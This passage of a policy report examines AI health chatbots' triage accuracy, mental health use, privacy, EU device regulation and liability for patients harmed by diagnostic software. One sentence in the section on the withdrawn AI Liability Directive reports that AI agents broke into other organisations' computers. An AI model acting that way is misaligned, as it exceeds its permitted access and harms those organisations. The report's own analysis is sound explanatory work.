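| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | 21% | 50% |

Every answer counted in the 50% included advice to see a doctor the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, the usual advice was to check glucose and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check them. A nurse on a telephone line might say much the same, but the four-letter scale has no category for conditional advice. A doctor reviewed 23 answers, many chosen because they were hard to score, and rated 20 as safe.

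Free-text answers scored better than multiple-choice ones in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in all 25 attempts when it could answer freely, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a lettered option.

These results undermine the headline that chatbots miss half of emergencies, but they don't show that chatbots are safe. Most models rated one of the asthma cases too low in every format, though the reviewing doctor doubted that it was an emergency. The models also received every relevant fact in one message, whereas many of the Oxford participants failed to provide all the facts that way. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose answers made emergency care depend on something the patient had to check or report. That is sensible advice for someone who will check and report as asked, but a confused patient with ketoacidosis may not.

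### Newer models

OpenAI has reported large improvements since these tests. For *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), it asked doctors to answer typical health questions without AI, but with unlimited time and internet access. Other doctors compared those answers with the models', reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the doctors' and found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI also reported that the share of health responses its monitors flagged for a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. In July, it described GPT-5.6 Sol, a model for paying users, as even stronger.

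The company designed and ran this evaluation of its own product, but the improvement is probably real, since language models in general improved quickly over the same period. The reviewers judged only the text of the answers. They did not observe whether a patient had mentioned her chest pain or went to hospital when told to, the two points where the Oxford participants had most of their trouble. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, argues that the real test is triage of actual patients, which he thinks human clinicians still do better (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

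OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, from November 2026, promises "stronger clinical answers" to clinicians rather than patients. Current chatbots may well be much safer for patients than those of 2024, but the most important test would be a trial in which members of the public use them to decide whether they need urgent care, and no such trial of models from late 2026 seems to have been published.

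Chatbots could be improved by having them ask about what the patient has left out, as a doctor does. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 13,917 people in the United States to five versions of a symptom-assessment chatbot in the Fitbit app. The researchers expected versions that ask follow-up questions to include the right condition among their top five more often than one that lets the user lead. Even a clear success would not establish that users then choose the right care, because the experiment concerns the quality of the diagnosis.

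### What patients gain

The main argument for chatbots is access. A man in a mountain village two hours from the nearest doctor can ask a chatbot at midnight, at little or no cost. He can't see a doctor that night, so the chatbot should be compared with a search engine or with waiting. In the Oxford study, people who used models did no better at choosing what to do than people who didn't, so in 2024 the advantage over a search engine was at best small, though it may be larger with newer models.

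A stronger argument for chatbots is that they work in many languages. A Ukrainian refugee in Poland can describe her symptoms in Ukrainian and get a discharge letter explained in plain words. All the Oxford participants spoke English, so the study doesn't show how much this helps or whether chatbots recognise emergencies as well in smaller languages. Mount Sinai, where Ramaswamy and colleagues work, lists use in languages other than English among the areas for further research in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*.

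Chatbots seem most useful when a mistake would do little harm. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists translating medical jargon, summarising test results, preparing questions for a doctor and brainstorming possible causes of symptoms. Brainstorming causes is riskier than the other uses because it is close to the task at which people with chatbots did worse than the control group, and a patient who settles on the wrong cause may stay at home instead of seeking care.

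Using a chatbot to prepare for an appointment has some experimental support. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 802 adults in the United States hold 866 conversations with either a chatbot designed for this purpose or a plainer one built on the same model. The specialised chatbot suited the patient's health context in 98.9% of cases, a rate 8.5% higher than the plainer one's. All the researchers worked for Google, whose app hosted the study, and no group went without a chatbot. Clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with patients' ratings, so a health service that judges its chatbot only by user satisfaction could miss poor advice.

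### Mental health and privacy

Port (2026), in *Patients trust AI health advice but expect doctors to take responsibility*, cites data from the United States and the United Kingdom in which 27% to 31% of adults use chatbots as emotional companions. This use carries a different risk from a missed ketoacidosis, because a suicidal person may never ask a medical question and the danger may build up over weeks of conversation. A test with single messages would not detect such a danger. Even in the single-message test of ChatGPT Health, alerts meant for suicidal users appeared inconsistently, according to Digital Health.

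In February 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published the results of its test of nine chatbot apps for friendship and mental health. It found that some replies to people in crisis were harmful and that the apps hardly ever referred users to professional help.

Researchers at Dartmouth College reported in 2025 that adults who used Therabot, their therapy chatbot, had a larger reduction in symptoms of depression and anxiety than people on a waiting list. However, staff monitored the conversations, and people who use ordinary chatbots don't have that supervision.

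In April 2024 WHO launched its own generative AI assistant for well-being, a prototype called S.A.R.A.H. that talks about subjects such as stress, diet and smoking in eight languages. WHO warned users that its answers might not always be accurate. That warning is probably enough for someone with a question about diet, but it would do little for someone in despair.

Privacy is a problem even when the advice is good. OpenAI promises not to train its models on medical records that users connect to ChatGPT, or on conversations that use those records. If a user types in her test results instead, only her ordinary settings protect them. When a user disconnects her records, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything that has entered her chat history stays until she deletes it. During early testing, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the dedicated health space,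 which had stronger protections.

### Why ChatGPT needs no medical certificate

Under EU law, whether a chatbot or other software counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker intends. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and supports medical care without replacing it. According to the preamble to the EU regulation, general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in healthcare, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

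If the woman with the three-day fever asked both Ada and ChatGPT, both might tell her to see a doctor the next day. Only Ada's maker needed a certificate before offering that advice, because it sells the app for assessing symptoms, whereas OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost anything.

The rule is reasonable because a general-purpose model also writes job applications and computer code, and its maker could hardly supply clinical evidence for every question users might ask. Medical encyclopaedias and search engines don't need certificates either, but that comparison gets weaker as chatbots become more personal, since an encyclopaedia doesn't contain advice for one particular woman about her fever.

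A disclaimer doesn't necessarily settle whether a chatbot has a medical purpose, because advertising counts too. OpenAI promotes its models' ability to recognise when someone may need urgent care, and more than 260 doctors have helped improve the models' health answers. A regulator could argue that this amounts to a medical purpose. OpenAI could reply that explaining a test result or advising someone to see a doctor is not a diagnosis. This uncertainty puts makers of certified symptom checkers at a disadvantage, because they pay for evidence and audits while competing with a product that needs neither.

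OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom out of its January launch, and in July it opened the health features only to users in the United States. It gave no reason in either announcement. Europeans can still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions, so the restriction stops them from connecting their medical records but not from getting medical advice.

### What European regulators have done

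European authorities have so far dealt mainly with what chatbots disclose and how they handle data. The AI Act's transparency rule now applies to chatbots, but Port doubts that telling people they are talking to a machine stops them from treating it as a person. Disclosure also doesn't affect whether the advice is right. In July 2025 Italy's data protection authority warned the public that uploading test results and scans to generative AI services could put their privacy at risk and lead to wrong interpretations.

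The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, published guidance in February 2025 on when mental health software counts as a medical device. This guidance, too, centres on the maker's intended purpose, so it helps a company that sells a therapy chatbot but does little about a general-purpose model that people use as a therapist. WHO's January 2024 guidance on generative AI has a similar limit, as it recommends that governments have a regulator assess and approve models "intended for use in health care or medicine".

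Kluge's demands in Lisbon would also do little for someone who consults ChatGPT on their own, since training health workers can't help a patient who never speaks to one. Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots with real users before deploying them in healthcare. A health service could easily require such testing before buying a symptom checker, but it has no contract with OpenAI covering the questions patients ask at home.

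## Who is responsible when AI contributes to harm

Better testing and monitoring might prevent some injuries, but they would not compensate a patient who has already been hurt. Madeira and colleagues point out that the AI Act sets duties meant to prevent harm but creates no right to compensation. WHO/Europe noted in November 2025 that people expect their doctor or nurse to answer for mistakes, and that AI changes this. Liability is so important to WHO's case because, of the three things Kluge wants every country to have, only liability standards could give an injured patient a claim.

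Suppose a 58-year-old postal worker falls and goes to a Portuguese hospital at night. The hospital's software finds no fracture on her hip X-ray, the emergency doctor accepts the result, and she goes home with painkillers. Two weeks later the broken bone has moved out of place. Surgeons replace the joint, but she has a permanent limp and can't return to her job.

### What the patient has to prove

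In most of Europe, a patient who claims compensation for a medical mistake must normally prove fault, damage and a causal link between them. Fault means that somebody took less care than the law requires. A patient who breaks her hip in a fall and is treated late can easily show damage, but she can claim only for the harm the delay added, because she would have needed treatment anyway.

The causal link is harder to prove. Suppose 90 of every 100 such patients walk normally again after prompt treatment, but only 60 do after a two-week delay. Of the 40 who limp after late treatment, ten would have limped even with prompt treatment, so the chance that the delay caused her limp is 30 in 40, or 75%. That would be enough for an English court, which requires only that the delay more likely than not caused the harm. German courts require much greater certainty but generally reverse the burden of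 proof after a gross medical error. French courts can award part of the loss for a missed chance of recovery.

If she blames the software, she also has to show that the doctor would have found the fracture without it. In the British eye-tracking study, the detection rate was 71% without the software's prompts and 39% with them. If those rates applied to hip fractures, then out of every 100 fractures the software missed, doctors using it would miss 61 and doctors working without it would miss 29. The chance that her doctor would have found the fracture without the software would then be 32 in 61, or 52%. Multiplied by the 75%, this gives a 39% chance that the software caused her limp, although each step was more likely than not.

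Courts rarely have such neat figures, but the example shows why adding software to a diagnosis can weaken a claim.

### The doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer

The claim against the doctor depends on whether a competent emergency doctor would have seen the crack. Another radiologist can give an opinion on that from the stored X-ray, even if nobody can explain the software's result. If the crack is obvious, the doctor was probably at fault. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* similarly suggests that a doctor who misses disease in a bowel or stomach examination probably remains responsible, because the AI only assists.

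If the crack is faint, the doctor can argue that a careful colleague would also have trusted a certified tool that is usually right. This defence may be weaker in Italy, where a September 2025 law reserves the final decision for the health professional.

Doctors also take a risk when they disagree with the software. *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), by Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, the Spanish Bioethics Committee and the Italian Committee for Bioethics, describes a highly accurate tool that gives a diagnosis without reasons. A doctor who wrongly overrules it may have to pay compensation and be unable to recover any of it from the manufacturer. Liability law may therefore strengthen automation bias. The committees want software to explain enough of its reasoning that courts can treat a doctor who misses its error like one who misses a colleague's mistake.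 Madeira and colleagues want psychiatrists to record why they followed or rejected an AI result in high-stakes cases. Such a note would help a court, but an emergency doctor may not have time to write one for every X-ray.

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs. It may also be negligent itself, for example if it never tested the software on its own X-rays or never trained the night staff. The patient would need internal records to prove this. She couldn't rely on the AI Act's duty to monitor the tool, because that duty doesn't apply to medical devices before August 2028. The hospital might also argue that few other hospitals monitor their tools. A court can still find a common practice careless, but it is easier to persuade a court that a hospital fell below the usual standard.

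The manufacturer is the hardest to sue for negligence. Perhaps the company trained the software mostly on X-rays of young adults, so it often misses fractures in the thinner bones of older women. The evidence is in the company's files, which the company may call trade secrets. An independent expert could test the software on other X-rays, but by then the company may have replaced the version that missed the patient's fracture.

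Each of the three can also blame the other two. If the patient sues only the doctor and the court finds that he could reasonably trust the software, she may have to bring a new claim against the manufacturer. If she sues all three, she may have to pay the legal costs of any defendant who wins.

### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

EU law has long offered a second route, product liability, which requires a defective product but no proof that the manufacturer was careless. The 1985 directive does not mention software, so lawyers disagreed about whether it covered a program sold on its own. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly defines software as a product but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

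The directive does not require a product to have a medical purpose. A patient harmed after following a general-purpose chatbot's advice could therefore at least attempt a claim, even though the chatbot needs no medical device certificate. Courts would still have to decide how safe users can expect the chatbot to be.

The postal worker must prove that the fracture software was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person can expect or that the law requires. One missed fracture doesn't prove a defect, because every diagnostic test misses some cases. If the manufacturer states in the instructions that the software misses one hip fracture in 20, and that rate is accurate, a court may well find no defect. Her case is much stronger if the software misses one in four among women over 50.

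The three ethics committees want "defect" to include poor performance, because a tool that overlooks a fracture may be inaccurate rather than unsafe in the usual sense. They admit that this would be a significant change to product liability. But the directive already requires courts to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed in that purpose. A patient's lawyer could argue that a tool for finding fractures exists to prevent the harm of a missed one.

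Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, for example with the X-ray and a radiologist's opinion, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. This might include its test results for older women, in a form that she and the judge can understand. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Only a defendant has this duty, so if she sues only the manufacturer, she has to use national procedural law to get the hospital's records.

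The directive also requires a court to presume part of the claimant's case in four situations. In the first three, the court presumes that the product was defective. In the fourth, it can presume the defect, the causal link between the defect and the harm, or both.

| Route | What she must show | Chances in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld evidence | The manufacturer did not disclose relevant evidence as required | Good, but only if the manufacturer refuses |
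| Breach of safety rules | The software broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | Possible under device law |
| Obvious malfunction | The software clearly failed in ordinary use | Poor, because one missed fracture may be within its normal error rate |
| Excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Probably the best, if she has some evidence of a pattern |

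If she establishes the defect, the court must also presume that it caused her injury when the injury is typical of such a defect. She may then not have to show what the doctor would have seen without the software. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that its tool finds fractures in older women as reliably as in other patients.

Simplifying EU law could make it harder for claimants to prove that medical software was defective, a consequence that neither side of the dispute has stressed. If the AI Act's training-data requirements applied to the software, a claimant could win a presumption of defect by showing that the manufacturer had broken them. If the EU moves medical devices out of the Act, claimants lose that option until device law contains an equivalent rule.

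The manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, that was within its control. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult here because a test on older women's X-rays would have revealed the weakness. A CE mark is not a defence in itself, since complying with the law protects the manufacturer only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

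If a defect and a third party's mistake, such as a doctor's, both contribute to a patient's harm, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover part from the hospital. This is one of the directive's main advantages for patients, who no longer have to work out how much of the harm each party caused.

National law still governs claims against the doctor and most claims against the hospital. A hospital that builds its own tool may be liable under the directive as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. But the directive covers only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity, and it is unclear whether a public hospital's work would count.

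### Where and when the directive applies

The new rules apply only to products that first reach the market or enter service on or after 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which would have left products from that one day under neither directive, and the EU corrected it in May 2026. If the hospital installed its fracture software in 2024, the 1985 directive still governs the claim. Most of the AI now in European hospitals is therefore outside the new rules. If a company sells software by subscription and updates it every month, courts will have to decide when an updated version becomes a new product.

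She has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her claim generally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury took a long time to appear. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep a high-risk system's logs for only six months, so the record of what the software displayed that night may be gone long before her deadline to sue.

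A directive also needs national legislation. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review from late summer, divides the 27 countries as follows:

- **Law adopted:** Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania.
- **Draft law prepared:** Belgium, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden.
- **First steps taken:** Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania.
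- **No known public progress:** Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Slovakia and the Netherlands also expected to adopt theirs in the autumn.

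Portugal, which hosted Kluge's conference, was among the five slowest countries to put the directive into national law. Without such a law, the postal worker generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, even if the hospital bought brand-new software. Portuguese courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and she might have a claim against the state for its delay.

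National laws will also differ, although the directive generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient. Finland doesn't allow manufacturers to argue that science could not have revealed the defect, an exception the directive permits. Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith says courts may have to decide whether this is allowed. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

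### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for negligence. Madeira and colleagues describe its two main tools. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about an AI system. They could also have presumed a causal link if a defendant had breached a relevant duty and the breach had probably influenced the system's output.

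The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it in October 2025. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was also part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

The dispute returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that AI companies should pay for harm just as the maker of an exploding phone charger would. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, also considers the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous AI agents. But the split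 doesn't entirely follow party lines. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the policy researcher Risto Uuk says the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss also sees gaps in the law.

They were mainly arguing about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers, not about hospitals. Kokalari's answer is incomplete for an injured patient, because a company can be fined under the AI Act but the patient gets no compensation from it. The Socialists and Greens have a better argument for new liability rules, but the withdrawn text would have done little for the postal worker. Its preamble excluded cases where AI only gave information or advice and a person made the decision, on the grounds that such harm can be traced to the person. A doctor who accepts a wrong result from fracture software is a clear example. The proposal would have been more useful to a patient whose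 eye disease was missed by software working without a doctor.

### WHO's policy brief and the four countries

WHO published a policy brief on liability in *Frontiers in Digital Health* on 10 November 2026. According to the summary in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026), the brief finds two main gaps. Complex AI systems make it hard for patients to establish fault and causation, and it is unclear how responsibility is divided among manufacturers, health professionals and organisations. WHO proposes measures to strengthen accountability, clarify responsibilities and make it easier for patients to obtain redress.

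WHO/Europe usually reports that only four of 50 countries have liability standards for AI in health. This shows that few governments have clarified how the law applies to AI, but patients in the other 46 countries can still sue a negligent doctor or hospital under general law. All 27 EU members also have product liability laws based on the 1985 directive, so at least 23 of the countries without AI standards already make manufacturers liable without proof of fault.

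Clearer rules could still decide the postal worker's case. A government could settle whether a doctor may rely on a certified tool, how long a hospital must keep its logs, and who has to prove what the software displayed. EU countries have little freedom to change the rules for manufacturers, because the new directive fixes most of them. In the EU, Kluge's call for national liability standards therefore applies mainly to doctors and hospitals, which the directive largely does not cover.

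### Whether stricter liability makes care safer

People who favour strict liability argue that companies test their products more carefully if they have to pay for the mistakes. This only works if patients discover the mistakes and sue. A woman who never learns that software misread her X-ray will probably blame the doctor or bad luck, so the manufacturer has no reason to change anything.

The opposing argument is that fear of legal claims keeps useful tools out of hospitals. The ethics committees warn that holding doctors as well as manufacturers strictly liable could discourage doctors from using AI.

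Some evidence suggests that liability changes how doctors behave. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively, making some decisions to protect themselves from legal claims. Younger and less experienced psychiatrists were more likely to do so, while having faced a complaint made less difference. But the survey covered one specialty in one country and did not concern AI. Because overruling a certified tool carries legal risk, a defensive doctor might even rely on AI more.

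Whether strict liability discourages a good tool depends largely on whether the same rule applies to care without AI. Suppose doctors at a hospital miss 100 of every 1,000 fractures. With the software they miss 60, including 15 they would have found without it, so patients are better off overall. If the hospital had to compensate every patient with a missed fracture, it would save money by using the software. But if it were strictly liable only for mistakes involving AI, and liable for the others only when a doctor was negligent, it might pay less by not using the software, even though its doctors would miss more fractures.

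The ethics committees' main proposal is for patients to claim from the hospital first, possibly without proving fault, whenever the harm depended on how an AI system worked. The hospital could then recover the money from the manufacturer, or from a doctor who was grossly negligent. Patients would have one obvious defendant and would not need to understand the software. A weakness of the proposal is that unless the same rule covered errors made without AI, such as a doctor missing a fracture, a cautious hospital director would have a financial reason to avoid AI.

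The committees also describe three approaches to doctors' liability. Under the first, doctors are not liable for relying on trustworthy AI, which encourages them to use it but also to trust it too much. Under the second, they are fully liable for every decision, which may lead them to ignore good advice. The third, which WHO discussed in its 2021 guidance, uses a fund to compensate patients without proof of fault. Developers pay for the fund through contributions or insurance. The committees expect most legal systems to combine these approaches, and suggest that governments test the combinations in a controlled setting before adopting them widely.

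A fund would probably help the postal worker most, because she could receive money without proving who was at fault. The Nordic countries already have schemes that compensate patients for medical injuries without requiring them to prove negligence. But a company that pays the same contribution however many fractures its software misses has little financial reason to improve it. Contributions that rise with the number of confirmed errors would reduce this problem, but only if hospitals looked for the errors and reported them.

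The new directive may eventually provide better evidence, because member states must publish their higher courts' final judgments under it and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The first evaluation of the directive is due by December 2030.
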